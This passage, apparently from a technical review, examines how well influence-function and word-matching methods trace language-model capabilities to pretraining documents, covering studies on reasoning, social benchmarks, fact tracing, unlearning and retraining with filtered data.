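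The lack of correlation between different types of problem suggests that averaging over a broad query set can mix skills that draw on different passages. A set labelled "mathematical reasoning" would do this if it combined slope problems with arithmetic. An evaluator can check for this before averaging by computing the same correlations and grouping the queries that correlate with each other.

High correlations show that the scores are consistent, not that they are accurate. All the queries share the same curvature approximation, so an error in it could also raise the correlations.

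### What the top passages contained

For each query, Ruis and colleagues looked for the answer in the top 500 passages, or 0.01% of the pool. They searched with keywords and a larger model, Command R+, and checked the hits by hand. For reasoning problems, they also counted cases in which the individual steps appeared in separate passages.

| Queries with the answer in the top 500 passages | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
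|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning problems | 7.4% | 0% |

The researchers attribute the larger model's lower factual figure to the more obscure questions it was asked, such as what year the Beinecke Library opened. Some passages containing the answer were in Spanish or Portuguese.

Absence from the pool does not explain why answers to the arithmetic problems were missing from the top 500. In a random part of the pool, the researchers found answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems, in passages that had not reached the top 500. The evidence that the pool contained answers is weaker for reasoning problems about slopes and linear equations, where the same search found answers to only three steps.

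The passages that did rank highly often showed how to do the task. For 16 of the 20 slope problems with the smaller model, and all 20 with the larger one, the top 100 passages included code or equations for calculating a slope. A few passages accounted for all these cases. Seven contained code, such as a JavaScript function that returns the equation of a line, and 13 contained equations. They did not have to contain the numbers in the query to rank highly.

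Code was important for all the reasoning tasks. Passages from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, appeared near the top of the rankings about ten times as often as their share of the corpus would predict, and those from other code sources about twice as often. But code was similarly over-represented at the bottom, among the passages that hurt the model most. Selecting or removing data by source would therefore affect both helpful and harmful passages.

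Individual passages also had less influence on reasoning than on facts, per nat of the model's answer, and total influence varied less from query to query. The difference was greater for the larger model. For the 35-billion-parameter model, however, the top passages held a slightly larger share of total influence on reasoning problems than on factual questions, so influence was not more evenly spread. Noise may explain this, since the top passage for the query with the most concentrated influence was unrelated to the question.

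If a model learned a hazardous skill the way it learns to find a slope, a search for pages that state dangerous answers would miss the pages it learned from. Many of those pages would explain general methods that the model also needs for harmless work.

### Averaging over regions of a corpus

Matlin and colleagues argue that the scores of individual documents are too noisy to show which parts of a corpus support a skill. They therefore averaged the scores within their 576 bins (24 topics by 24 formats). If $D_k$ is the set of sampled documents in bin $k$, its score on a query set $Q$ is

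$$S(k,Q)=\frac{1}{|D_k|}\sum_{z\in D_k}\;\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}s(z,q).$$

The researchers averaged the query gradients for each benchmark and used the mean to compute each document's capability score. They then averaged these scores over as many as 10,000 documents, which reduces independent errors by a factor of up to 100. As a result, the method can identify a kind of text that matters, such as question-and-answer forums about social life, but not the specific pages.

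Matlin and colleagues chose four multiple-choice benchmarks that separate the subject of a question from the kind of thinking it requires. To test reasoning, they used SocialIQA, which has 10,000 questions about everyday social situations, and ARC-Challenge, which has 1,172 science questions that take several steps to answer. To test knowledge of the same two domains, they used 3,077 social science questions and 3,018 science and mathematics (STEM) questions from MMLU. SocialIQA should resemble the MMLU social science questions if subject matters most, or ARC-Challenge if reasoning does.

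Like Ruis and colleagues, they took document gradients from the base model and query gradients from the instruction-tuned one. They also built part of TrackStar's correction from the benchmark questions. This can suppress a subject that the questions share, so the map may understate how much that subject matters.

Finally, they standardised the bin scores for each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a bin that scores +2 is two standard deviations above that benchmark's average.

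### A benchmark with its own profile

SocialIQA's scores were not similar to those for either of the benchmarks it was expected to resemble. Across the 576 bins, they had a correlation of 0.06 with the scores for MMLU social science, 0.22 with those for ARC-Challenge and 0.09 with those for MMLU STEM. The scores for these three benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.76 to 0.86.

The range of 0.76 to 0.86 may be too high, because two figure captions in the paper put its lower end at 0.53. The researchers also report an outlier statistic of 0.52, which is the average correlation among the other three benchmarks minus their average correlation with SocialIQA. The higher range would make this statistic at least 0.67, so the lower figure in the captions is more consistent with it, although SocialIQA is the outlier in both cases.

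Technical documentation was the highest-scoring format for three of the four benchmarks, with averages between 1.97 and 2.40, but it averaged only 0.44 for SocialIQA. Pages about social life scored above average for SocialIQA and below average for the other three. News articles scored below average for all four. A model plausibly learns more about feelings and intentions from people discussing their relationships than from technical documentation.

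The similarity of the other three profiles is harder to interpret. The bin of industrial documentation ranked first for social science exams, STEM exams and ARC-Challenge, and second for SocialIQA, even though the social science and STEM exams cover very different material. Text that helps on every exam may teach something general, such as precise technical prose or the style of a multiple-choice answer. Its high rank is therefore only weak evidence of where knowledge of any one subject came from.

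### The bin of literature and customer support

SocialIQA's top bin was literature crossed with customer support, with a score of +16.0. The whole corpus has only about 34,000 documents in this bin, and those sampled averaged 245 words. The customer support format is meant for troubleshooting guides, but Matlin and colleagues describe the bin's contents as short question-and-answer text from book clubs. They suggest that this kind of dialogue supports social reasoning.

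A score this extreme affects every summary of the map. The squares of the 576 standardised scores add up to 576, and this bin contributes 256 of that, or 44% of the variation in SocialIQA's profile. We can calculate what the correlations would be without this bin from the published figures.

| Benchmark | Score of this bin | Correlation with SocialIQA | Correlation without this bin |
|---|---|---|---|
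| MMLU social science | −7.31 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| ARC-Challenge | −1.92 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| MMLU STEM | −5.75 | 0.09 | 0.35 |

SocialIQA would still differ from the others, but by much less. This arithmetic only partly supports Matlin and colleagues' claim that no single bin drives the effect.

The bin matters even more for their finding that the social and scientific benchmarks differ more on reasoning than on knowledge. They base this on the largest gap between topic averages, which is 0.91 for the reasoning pair (on literature) and 0.63 for the knowledge pair (on software development). Each topic average covers 24 bins, so the odd bin alone contributes 17.92 / 24, or about 0.75, to the 0.91 gap. Without it, the largest gap for the reasoning pair would be 0.67 (on travel), barely larger than the gap for the knowledge pair. The results for documentation and social life are more robust because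 they don't depend on this bin.

The bin's extreme scores may have a simpler cause than dialogue, which is that its documents resemble each other. TrackStar scales every gradient to length 1, and a bin's score is the dot product of the mean query gradient and the mean document gradient. The mean document gradient is longer when the documents are alike, because the gradients of unlike documents mostly cancel. For a large bin, the length of this mean is roughly the square root of the mean cosine between the document gradients, so it is 0.1 when that cosine is 0.01 and 0.5 when it is 0.25. A bin full of pages that follow one template could therefore get extreme scores on many benchmarks, some positive and some negative, even if each page had little effect.

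This explanation would fit the scores of +16.0, −7.31 and −5.75 for the same text. It would also fit another small bin of short pages, history crossed with customer support, which averaged −9.26 on six further tests. Nobody has tested it, but measuring how similar the documents in each bin are would be an easy check.

Splitting the questions by whether the model answered them correctly gives inconclusive evidence. The bin scored 17.6 on SocialIQA questions that the model got right and 4.5 on those it got wrong, which suggests a link with success. But it also ranked first for a test of judgments about justice on which the model scored 42.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The model doesn't have the skill this test measures, so the bin's top rank there can't identify the skill's source.

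### Other tests of social reasoning

Matlin and colleagues ran the same analysis on further benchmarks, including tests of pragmatics, moral judgment and theory of mind (the ability to work out what other people believe and want). Many had a different profile from SocialIQA. Ten of SocialIQA's top 20 bins were conversational or personal text. For NegotiationToM, which asks what negotiators want and believe, 18 of the top 20 were documentation, academic writing, legal notices and similar formats. The bins that supported the largest number of social tests also tended to score well for ARC-Challenge and MMLU STEM.

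The separate profile may therefore reflect SocialIQA itself more than social reasoning. An evaluator who used one benchmark to represent a hazardous capability could likewise mistake the benchmark's profile for the capability's, and would only notice by tracing a second benchmark for the same capability.

### How weighting by size changes the map

Each bin's score is an average per document, so it doesn't show how much the bin contributed in total. The total also depends on how many documents the corpus contains:

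$$\text{total}(k,Q) = N_k \times S(k,Q),$$

where $N_k$ is the number of documents in the full corpus and $S$ is the score before standardising. The bin of academic writing on science and technology has 44.4 million documents, about 1,300 times as many as literature crossed with customer support. Its documents would need only one 1,300th of the average influence to contribute as much.

When the researchers weighted the bins by token count, the largest positive contributions to SocialIQA came instead from big technical and tutorial bins. The bin for literature crossed with customer support still had the highest average, but it was too small to add much to the total.

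A developer who wants to remove a capability while deleting as little as possible can use the average, which shows where removing a document would have the most effect. The total shows how much of the capability would remain afterwards. If most of the support comes from huge bins of mildly helpful text, deleting the bins with the highest averages would leave most of the capability in place.

### Making the model forget the top documents

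Matlin and colleagues tested whether high-scoring documents matter by trying to make the base model unlearn them. For each topic and benchmark, they selected the 200 documents with the most influence on the benchmark and 200 random documents from the same topic. The random documents control for the topic and for the general harm that unlearning does.

The unlearning method, NGDiff, uses one gradient from the documents to forget and another from a large, varied set of documents to retain. It scales both to the same length and subtracts:

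$$g = \frac{g_{\text{retain}}}{\lVert g_{\text{retain}}\rVert} - \frac{g_{\text{forget}}}{\lVert g_{\text{forget}}\rVert}.$$

A training step against $g$ lowers the loss on the retained documents and raises it on the documents to forget. Training stops once the model's loss on the documents to forget reaches the original model's loss on scrambled copies of them. It also stops if performance on a general exam falls below 90% of its starting level. Training changes only a small set of weights added to the attention layers, so the MLP layers, which hold most of the model's parameters, stay the same.

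The researchers ran each comparison with three random seeds, which gave 72 pairs of runs per benchmark. The table shows how much more accuracy the model lost after forgetting the top-ranked documents than after forgetting random ones.

| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Median extra loss, in points | 95% interval | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 80.3% | 1.60 | 1.30 to 2.20 | 0.00001 |
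| MMLU STEM | 59.7% | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 | 0.028 |
| MMLU social science | 75.2% | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 | 0.227 |
| ARC-Challenge | 83.4% | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 | above 0.99 |

The effect on SocialIQA is fairly convincing, though the p-value in the table overstates the evidence. The three seeds for a topic are repeated runs of the same comparison, so the 72 pairs are not independent. A test on the 24 topic averages gives p = 0.022. The effect is also small. The extra loss is 1.6 points on a benchmark where the model starts at 80.3%, which is far from removing the capability.

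SocialIQA may also be unusually easy to damage. In a separate experiment, unlearning documents chosen for their influence on ARC-Challenge lowered ARC-Challenge accuracy by 0.3 points on average and SocialIQA accuracy by 1.8. Unlearning documents from the same topic that rank highly for a different benchmark would be a useful further control. If that harmed SocialIQA as much, the highly ranked documents would be ones that disrupt the model generally.

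The ARC-Challenge result is weak evidence of whether its document ranking is good. Across 25 ways of choosing documents, the average drop in performance on that benchmark was within one standard deviation of zero. When no choice of documents hurts performance, the test can't distinguish a good ranking from a bad one.

### Whether the damage stays on target

A developer who removes a hazardous skill wants to keep the others. Matlin and colleagues measure this with a selectivity ratio. If $\gamma(b)$ is the change in accuracy on the target benchmark $b$, then

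$$\text{selectivity}(b)=\frac{|\gamma(b)|}{\tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{b'\neq b}|\gamma(b')|}.$$

A value of 1 means the target changed as much as the other three benchmarks did on average. The ratio is unstable when the changes are small, as they were for most of these benchmarks.

For each benchmark, the researchers first unlearned the top 200 documents in the topic that contained the benchmark's highest-scoring bin. For MMLU STEM the selectivity was 0.04, so the other benchmarks changed about 25 times as much as the target. For SocialIQA it was 8.63, lower than for random documents from the same topic (11.58) or for the most influential documents from the whole corpus, regardless of topic (14.37).

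Other versions of the comparison favoured restricting the forget set to one topic. For SocialIQA, the selectivity of the single-topic set divided by that of the unrestricted set was 0.60 in the experiment above, 1.33 when averaged over several seeds, and 1.99 in an analysis that used 2,000 documents and estimated the unrestricted result instead of running it. Because the result reverses with these choices, the comparison only weakly supports either approach.

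The researchers then ran a pilot in which they unlearned three candidate topics for each benchmark and kept the most selective one. The single-topic sets chosen this way were 2.17 times as selective as the unrestricted set for SocialIQA and 1.45 times for MMLU STEM, but 0.15 times for MMLU social science and 0.87 times for ARC-Challenge. Keeping the best of three favours the single-topic sets, because the unrestricted set was not picked from several candidates.

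The largest effect in the study came from unlearning documents about social life, which lowered accuracy on three parts of ToMBench, a theory-of-mind test, by 24.4 points more than a control (95% interval 10.8 to 38.0). Unlearning documents about science had almost no effect. This makes sense, but the influence scores did not predict it, since they ranked social life only in the middle of the 24 topics. Across all topics, the rank correlation between influence and damage from unlearning was about zero.

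### What one trained model can show

Both groups scored a sample of the corpus, and a sample finds common kinds of document more reliably than rare ones. If the sample includes one document in 1,000, and 100 pages in the full corpus contain the answer to a question, the sample has about a 10% chance of including any of them. If 100,000 pages explain the method, it will include about 100. Pages explaining the method would then be prominent in a ranking of the sample even if the model had relied on the answer pages.

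Ruis and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but consider it unlikely, because many answers to arithmetic steps were in the pool without ranking highly, and because the correlations disappeared for the control queries. It would also be odd for a model to rely on rare pages to subtract and multiply small numbers. These arguments are good for simple arithmetic but weaker for a specialised laboratory skill, where a few rare documents could plausibly matter a great deal.

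Each map also comes from very few training runs. The two Cohere models shared their data, and the OLMo 3 results come from a single model. Matlin and colleagues have begun to repeat their analysis on two other open models, Comma 7B and DCLM 7B, but list those results as pending. If the odd bin of book-club pages comes from a quirk of one corpus, it should not appear in the others.

Unlearning intervenes on a trained model by raising its loss on some documents while holding it steady elsewhere. This is close to the local response that influence functions approximate, so unlearning tests whether the scores predict changes to the finished model. It provides less evidence about how the model acquired the skill, because it doesn't leave the documents out of training.

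The size of the SocialIQA result illustrates the difference. The corpus has 1.26 billion unique documents, and leaving 200 of them out of pretraining would almost certainly have no measurable effect on accuracy. But unlearning 200 top-ranked documents lowered accuracy by 1.6 points more than unlearning random ones. The unlearning steps must have disrupted something that the model uses well beyond those 200 documents and could have learned from many others.

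## Whether the rankings find documents known to teach something

Nobody knows which documents taught OLMo 3 to reason about social situations, so researchers can't check a ranking of its corpus against the right answer. Instead, they test rankings on individual facts whose source documents are known. Some researchers label the documents in an existing corpus that state a fact. Others invent a fact, write documents about it and train a model on them. In both cases, they then trace the model's answers and count how many of the known documents rank near the top.

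Studies measure success differently, so their scores are not comparable. Suppose 50 documents state a fact, and a ranking places 20 of them in its top 50, including three in its top ten. Recall@50, the share of the 50 documents that appear in the top 50, is 0.40. Precision@10, the share of the top ten that state the fact, is 0.30. The recall@10 that Chang and colleagues report requires only one such document in the top ten, so this fact would count as a complete success.

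### Fact tracing with TrackStar and BM25

Chang and colleagues traced 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located, through their 8-billion-parameter model. In one test, TrackStar ranked 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia, and an average of 2.5 sentences per fact were labeled as stating it. In another, it ranked all 365 million passages of C4, and the researchers used a second language model to judge whether each top passage supported the fact.

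TrackStar was compared with two search methods that don't use the traced model, BM25 and Gecko. BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Gecko compares the meanings of texts using embeddings. Each method's ranking would be the same even if the model had never trained on the corpus.

| Documents chosen by | Recall@10, Wikipedia | Effect on the answer | Recall@10, C4 | Effect on the answer |
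|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.773 | +0.41 | 0.845 | +0.83 |
| Gecko | 0.794 | +0.31 | 0.826 | +0.54 |
| TrackStar | 0.496 | +0.90 | 0.515 | +2.11 |
| The labels themselves | – | +0.52 | – | – |

The effect is the average rise in the probability of the right answer, in percentage points, after one more training step on one of the chosen documents. BM25 and Gecko found support for far more facts than TrackStar did, but TrackStar's documents had more than twice the effect. They also had more effect than the sentences labelled as stating the fact.

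The training-step measure favours gradient methods, because a gradient score approximates the effect of one such step. Even so, on C4, ranking by the unnormalised dot product of gradients raised the probability by only 0.04 points, often because it picked long, irrelevant passages with large gradients.

Some of the top documents that don't state the fact are plausible influences. For the city in which Alemayehu Shumye died, TrackStar ranked a biography of a professor named Alemayehu first. A model that has learned nothing about Shumye could still predict Addis Ababa from the name. Other top documents are noise, such as a podcast announcement for the city where Cadillac was founded. For facts of moderate frequency, close to 40% of the top ten passages stated the fact, and another 40% matched at least part of one of the names in it.

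The size of the pool also matters a great deal. Earlier tests had ranked the supporting sentences against only 300 others per fact. Chang and colleagues reproduced that setting and got a mean reciprocal rank (the average of one divided by the rank of the first supporting sentence) of 0.401 for TRAK. With all 19.6 million sentences in the pool, it fell to 0.001. They attribute the drop to the type of gradient TRAK uses and its lack of normalisation, both of which apparently did little harm in the smaller pool.

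### The Controlled Attribution Benchmark

BM25 has beaten gradient methods on some fact-tracing benchmarks and lost to them on others. Yu and colleagues point out that these benchmarks differ in corpus, queries and task, so nobody can tell why. Their Controlled Attribution Benchmark changes one property of the training data at a time.

In the main task, Qwen3.5-4B learns 50 invented functions that each return a constant. The function names and values are new tokens, so they can't have appeared in the pretraining data. A language model wrote the documents in seven styles, including tutorials, unit tests and cheat sheets. The queries use inputs and a phrasing that don't appear in any of these documents, so the model has to generalise a little.

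Yu and colleagues varied the number of documents per function from 1 to 50. For a function with $N$ documents, they measured the share of those documents that appeared in the top $N$. A random ranking would score 0.02.

| Method | 1 document | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, 4,000 coordinates | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| TRAK, 126,976 coordinates | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
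| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| TrackStar | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Plain dot product | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Redundancy makes the documents harder to find, as influence theory would suggest. When many documents teach the same function, the true influence of each is close to zero, so small errors can determine the ranking. But much of TRAK's collapse comes from compressing the gradients too far, since with the wider projection it still recovers half the documents.

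Increasing redundancy also reduced the number of times a model trained on each document. Every model in the table trained for about 1,000 steps, which meant 200 passes over each document when there was one per function but only four when there were 50. Weaker memorisation of each document could account for some of the decline.

Yu and colleagues added one distractor per real document, with each distractor in the same format as the queries. TRAK's recall fell to 0.01 or less at every level of redundancy, and EK-FAC's average recall fell from 0.59 to 0.06. BM25 still averaged 0.96, because the name of the queried function appears only in the right documents.

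Ranking a distractor highly is only partly a mistake. Each distractor ends in the same value as the queried function, so training on it plausibly makes that value more likely after a query in the same format. But it can't be the source of the fact, because it never mentions that function.

A second task is closer to a skill. Its documents teach rules for sorting objects into two queues, for example that a suitcase goes to Birch if it has a red strap and otherwise to Cedar. Each document states a rule and lists eight worked cases. The query describes a new kind of object, such as a valise, with a combination of properties that the documents don't include. No gradient method recovered more than 32% of the right documents at any level of redundancy. BM25 recovered all of them, because the query uses the same property words as the documents for its rule.

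### How averaging over tokens hides the evidence

Yu and colleagues traced these failures to the way a document's score combines its tokens. A document's loss is the average of the losses on its $T$ tokens, so its influence score is an average too:

$$I(z,q)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}s_t, \qquad s_t=(1-p_t)\,s_t^{\text{odds}}.$$

Here $s_t$ is the contribution of the loss on token $t$, $p_t$ is the probability the model gives that token, and $s_t^{\text{odds}}$ is the contribution the token would make if the loss were the negative log-odds. The choice of loss matters for training documents because they contain many tokens, which the model predicts with varying confidence.

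Suppose a document has 240 tokens, of which five give the value of the function. Each of the five has a log-odds score of 2, but the model has learned the fact and predicts them with a probability of 0.99. Under the ordinary loss, they score only 0.02 each, or 0.1 in total. If the other 235 tokens have unrelated scores with a standard deviation of 0.1, their sum is typically about 1.5 in either direction, much larger than the 0.1 from the five tokens that give the value.

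With log-odds, the five tokens contribute 10. If the model predicts the other tokens with a probability of one half, their scores double and typically sum to about 3, so the evidence stands out. Keeping only the ten highest-scoring tokens removes most of the remaining noise.

In the benchmark, these two changes worked best together. With 50 documents per function and distractors present, the plain dot product recovered 1% of the right documents for one model. Keeping the top ten tokens alone raised this to 30%, switching to log-odds alone raised it to 35%, and doing both raised it to 100%. On the sorting task, the ordinary loss gave the highest scores to the names of objects, while log-odds gave them to the words for the right queue. The table shows average recall before and after both changes.

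| Method | Functions | Functions with distractors | Sorting rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain dot product | 0.07 to 1.00 | 0.00 to 0.99 | 0.04 to 0.31 |
| EK-FAC | 0.59 to 1.00 | 0.06 to 1.00 | 0.19 to 0.55 |
| TrackStar | 0.14 to 0.96 | 0.03 to 0.13 | 0.07 to 0.32 |

Six methods allow both changes and normally use the ordinary loss. Their average gains ranged from 35 points (TrackStar) to 72 points (the plain dot product).

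Document length explains much of the trouble with distractors. Distractors have about 12 tokens, compared with about 240 for the real documents, so averaging dilutes their scores far less. With log-odds and an average over all tokens, the plain dot product recovered only 5% of the right documents. Summing the token scores instead raised this to 85%. Yu and colleagues suspect that TrackStar failed to recover because its normalisation also favours short documents, but they haven't verified this.

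When tracing a capability, changing the loss is easier than selecting tokens. An evaluator can build a gradient index from log-odds gradients with little extra work. Selecting tokens requires a score for each token, which an index with one vector per document doesn't contain, so the evaluator would have to store far more or process the documents again for each new query set.

It is also uncertain how well the gains would carry over to pretraining. These models trained intensively on at most a few thousand documents and lost much of their general ability. The original model scored 49.5% on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, while the three fine-tuned models that Yu and colleagues tested scored between 19.7% and 33.9%. A pretrained model is much less likely to have memorised its documents this thoroughly, so the ordinary loss may obscure less of the evidence.

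### Removing the labelled documents

Yu and colleagues also tested their changes on real facts, using a benchmark called FTRACE-TREX. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a model with 300 million parameters, on 1.56 million examples made from Wikipedia sentences. They then picked 50 facts the model had learned during this training. Labels mark 11,522 examples as stating one of these facts, about 230 per fact.

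For each method, they removed the 11,522 examples it ranked highest, fine-tuned the original model again on the rest and measured the loss of accuracy. Models retrained on all the examples answered an average of 86% of the 50 questions correctly. The losses below are in percentage points.

| Examples removed | Share of labelled examples among them | Loss on the 50 facts | Loss on similar facts |
|---|---|---|---|
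| All labelled examples | 100% | 9 | 1.1 |
| BM25 | 76% | 15 | 2.4 |
| Plain dot product, ordinary loss | 8% | 7 | 3.1 |
| Plain dot product, log-odds | 17% | 22 | 8.4 |
| TRAK, published version | 13% | 8 | 4.2 |
| TRAK, log-odds | 24% | 40 | 11.7 |
| EK-FAC, ordinary loss | 17% | 30 | 10.9 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds | 27% | 44 | 15.3 |

Removing every labelled example lowered the score by only 9 points. Removing the examples EK-FAC selected lowered it by 30 points with the ordinary loss and 44 with log-odds, although most of those examples carried no label for these facts. The published version of TRAK and the plain dot product selected examples whose removal had about as little effect as removing the labelled ones. Adding token selection to log-odds increased EK-FAC's drop only slightly here, to 46 points.

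The model must have been able to learn most of these facts from examples without the label. Some of those examples may state the fact anyway, because the labels were produced automatically and missed some cases. Others probably help indirectly. Removing the examples that EK-FAC chose using log-odds lowered performance by 15 points on similar facts, meaning others with the same relation (such as place of birth), so some of the examples must have taught the general pattern.

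A low recall score can mean that the method missed the documents that mattered, or that it correctly ranked more important ones above them. In the tests with invented functions, a low score mainly indicates a miss, because only the planted documents connect each function to its value. Changing the loss raised recall from 0.07 to nearly 1, so the gradients must already have contained the evidence. On FTRACE-TREX, by contrast, BM25 found 76% of the labelled examples and EK-FAC found 17%, yet removing the examples EK-FAC chose did twice as much damage.

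Using log-odds increased both the share of labelled examples found and the damage from removal for all three gradient methods. For TRAK, the share nearly doubled and the damage grew about fivefold. This suggests that using log-odds makes the influence estimates more accurate, rather than just better at matching text.

### Grammar and facts in models trained from scratch

Labels show that a document contains a piece of knowledge, but the model may have learned it elsewhere. To test directly where the knowledge came from, Sindlinger and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models on as many as 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contain a chosen fact or point of grammar. They then traced only the queries that the model trained with those sentences got right and the model trained without them got wrong.

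The training sentences were ranked by their influence on the right version of a test sentence minus their influence on the wrong version. The table gives results for the largest models, and the last column is for whichever influence method did best.

| Point of grammar | Example | Accuracy with and without the target sentences | Precision@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there are" | "There are few cars" | 98.1%, 91.3% | 86% |
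| Word order in questions | "Which girls ran?" | 58.7%, 44.5% | at most 51% |
| Words that need a negative | "I'm not playing anymore" | 86.0%, 54.0% | at most 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself" | 75.0%, 49.9% | 30% |

The target sentences had a higher average influence score than the other sentences in the large majority of combinations of method, training budget and point of grammar. But for reflexive pronouns, seven of the top ten sentences were not target sentences, even with the best method.

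Target sentences can score higher on average than other sentences and still be rare at the top of the ranking. Suppose that 1% of 5 million sentences contain the target, and that their scores average half a standard deviation higher than the rest. If the scores follow a normal distribution, only about one of the top ten will be a target sentence, because the other sentences are so numerous that a few reach extreme scores by chance. This supports Matlin and colleagues' decision to average scores over large groups of documents.

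Most of the other sentences in the top ten were related to the point of grammar. A sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model with "The boy hurt himself", because the pronoun in both agrees with "boy". But the filtered models also trained on such sentences and still failed these queries. This indirect evidence was not enough without the target sentences, though it may have helped alongside them. Some failures may also be due to chance differences between two training runs, since each model had only one random seed.

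Facts were harder to trace than most of the grammar. The best precision@10 was 35% for a model trained on Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, and 26% for one trained on Wikipedia. For the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France. Fragments, such as a place name with a date, made up 22%. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these to normalising gradients, which gives more weight to a single mention in a short text.

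Facts were also harder to remove. Filtering lowered accuracy from 18.8% to 15.1% for the Common Corpus model and from 20.5% to 17.3% for the Wikipedia model. As on FTRACE-TREX, the models kept most of their accuracy without the sentences that most obviously supported the answers.

BM25 found sentences with reflexive pronouns perfectly, because the right and wrong versions differ only in a word such as "himself". It matched the best influence method on word order in questions but did worse than that method on the other two points of grammar and on facts. For facts, subtracting the score for the wrong answer leaves BM25 with little to search for except the name of the right answer, so it ranks any sentence about France roughly as highly as one that places Paris in France.

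### Skills that no document states

All of these tests start from a list of documents that contain what the model learned. A skill such as troubleshooting an experiment may have no such list, in which case recall is undefined. Sindlinger and colleagues leave to future work the properties that models learn from interactions between examples.

Grammar and the sorting rules come closest to a skill. A sentence containing "himself" illustrates a rule without stating it, and the sorting queries require the model to apply a rule to an unfamiliar object. Even with log-odds and token selection, EK-FAC's recall on the sorting rules was 0.87 with five documents per rule and 0.41 with 50. A widely taught laboratory skill would have far more than 50 relevant documents, and most of them would not state a rule as plainly as the sorting documents do.

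Word matching would probably lose much of its advantage on a skill, because a question and the documents that helped the model answer it may share no name or rare word. Token selection may also help less, because a tutorial can teach through a long explanation instead of a few decisive words. The best results already required more tokens for the sorting rules than for the functions.

A planted test could still cover skills if retraining supplied the correct answers. Researchers could invent a procedure and write some documents that explain it, some that show worked examples and some that teach only one of its steps. They could then retrain the model without each type in turn to measure how much the skill depends on it, and compare the ranking with the results. This is feasible when fine-tuning a model the size of Qwen3.5-4B, but each type of document needs at least one separate training run,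 which would take a great deal of compute for pretraining.

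## What happens when the top-ranked documents are removed and the model is retrained

The most direct test of a capability ranking is to delete the top-ranked documents, retrain the model and see what it can still do. Training on less data may make any model slightly worse, so as a control, researchers usually also retrain with the same number of random documents removed. The results vary widely. Deleting top-ranked sentences damaged the grammar of small models far more than random deletion did, but similar deletions mostly failed to remove the habits of a larger chat assistant.

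### Grammar without the most influential indirect evidence

Dai and colleagues trained five 67-million-parameter language models, differing only in their starting weights, on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. For each of 15 points of grammar, they scored every training sentence with EK-FAC against one mean query gradient, using a loss on the margin between right and wrong sentences. They also normalised the scores so that sentences with large gradients would not dominate.

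To find out how much a model learns from indirect evidence, the researchers first used hand-written rules to set aside the direct evidence, meaning sentences that contain the construction in question. They then deleted the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained each model from the same starting weights, with the data in the same order. As a control, they deleted 60,000 random sentences of the same length and with similarly common words.

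For every point of grammar and every model, deleting the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than the control did. Averaged over the five models, the extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The table gives six of the 15 results.

| Example of the construction | All data | Without random sentences | Without influential sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There aren't many lights darkening" | 96.4% | 96.8% | 92.4% |
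| "Craig explored that grocery store" | 94.1% | 94.2% | 85.6% |
| "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" | 90.1% | 90.1% | 80.4% |
| "Only Bill would ever complain" | 81.9% | 83.9% | 42.0% |
| "A lot of actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves" | 59.1% | 62.1% | 33.6% |
| "It's herself who Karen criticized" | 55.4% | 50.7% | 6.3% |

In the test, the model chooses between two sentences, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. On four points of grammar, accuracy fell from above 50% to below it, and in the last row of the table it fell to 6.3%. Merely losing the rule would have brought accuracy down to about 50%, but these models consistently preferred the wrong sentence, probably because the deletion removed training sentences that favour the right answer and kept those that favour the wrong one. Dai and colleagues caution that where a model had barely learned a rule, the deletion may only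 have shifted its preferences about the templates in the test.

The largest losses were mostly on rules where the models' starting accuracy was low (the rank correlation between starting accuracy and extra loss was −0.78). On the five rules with a starting accuracy of at least 90%, the extra loss was between 3.2 and 11.7 points, and accuracy stayed above 80%. Deletion weakened the skill on these five rules, which are the better guide to its effect on established skills.

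Deleting the evidence for one rule mainly affected that rule, lowering accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points and on the other rules by a median of 0.3. The main exceptions were closely related rules. Agreement between "this" or "those" and a noun counts as one rule when the noun follows directly and as another when an adjective comes between them. Deleting the evidence for either lowered accuracy on the other by about 8 points, and the two sets of 60,000 sentences overlapped by 38%.

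Word matching could not replace the influence scores. When Dai and colleagues deleted the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest, accuracy was usually about the same as after random deletion. For the five rules that had at least 60,000 sentences of direct evidence, they tried deleting direct evidence instead, and this also reduced accuracy less than deleting the influential indirect evidence. That comparison is biased towards the indirect evidence, because the researchers picked the direct sentences at random rather than by influence. For one of the rules, 87% of the direct evidence stayed in the corpus.

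The share of direct evidence depends on how many top-ranked sentences are counted. Before filtering, direct evidence made up at most 34% of the top 60,000 sentences for any rule, and the median was 5.7%. For sentences of the "there aren't many" type, it made up 90% of the top 100 but only 15% of the top 60,000. Someone who read only those top 100 would conclude that the model had learned the rule from examples of it.

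Some of the indirect evidence is probably direct evidence that the rules missed. Several rules match particular words, so "those products" counted as indirect evidence for agreement only because "products" was not on the list. Nobody checked a sample by hand to see how common this is.

### Assistant behaviours in OLMo 3

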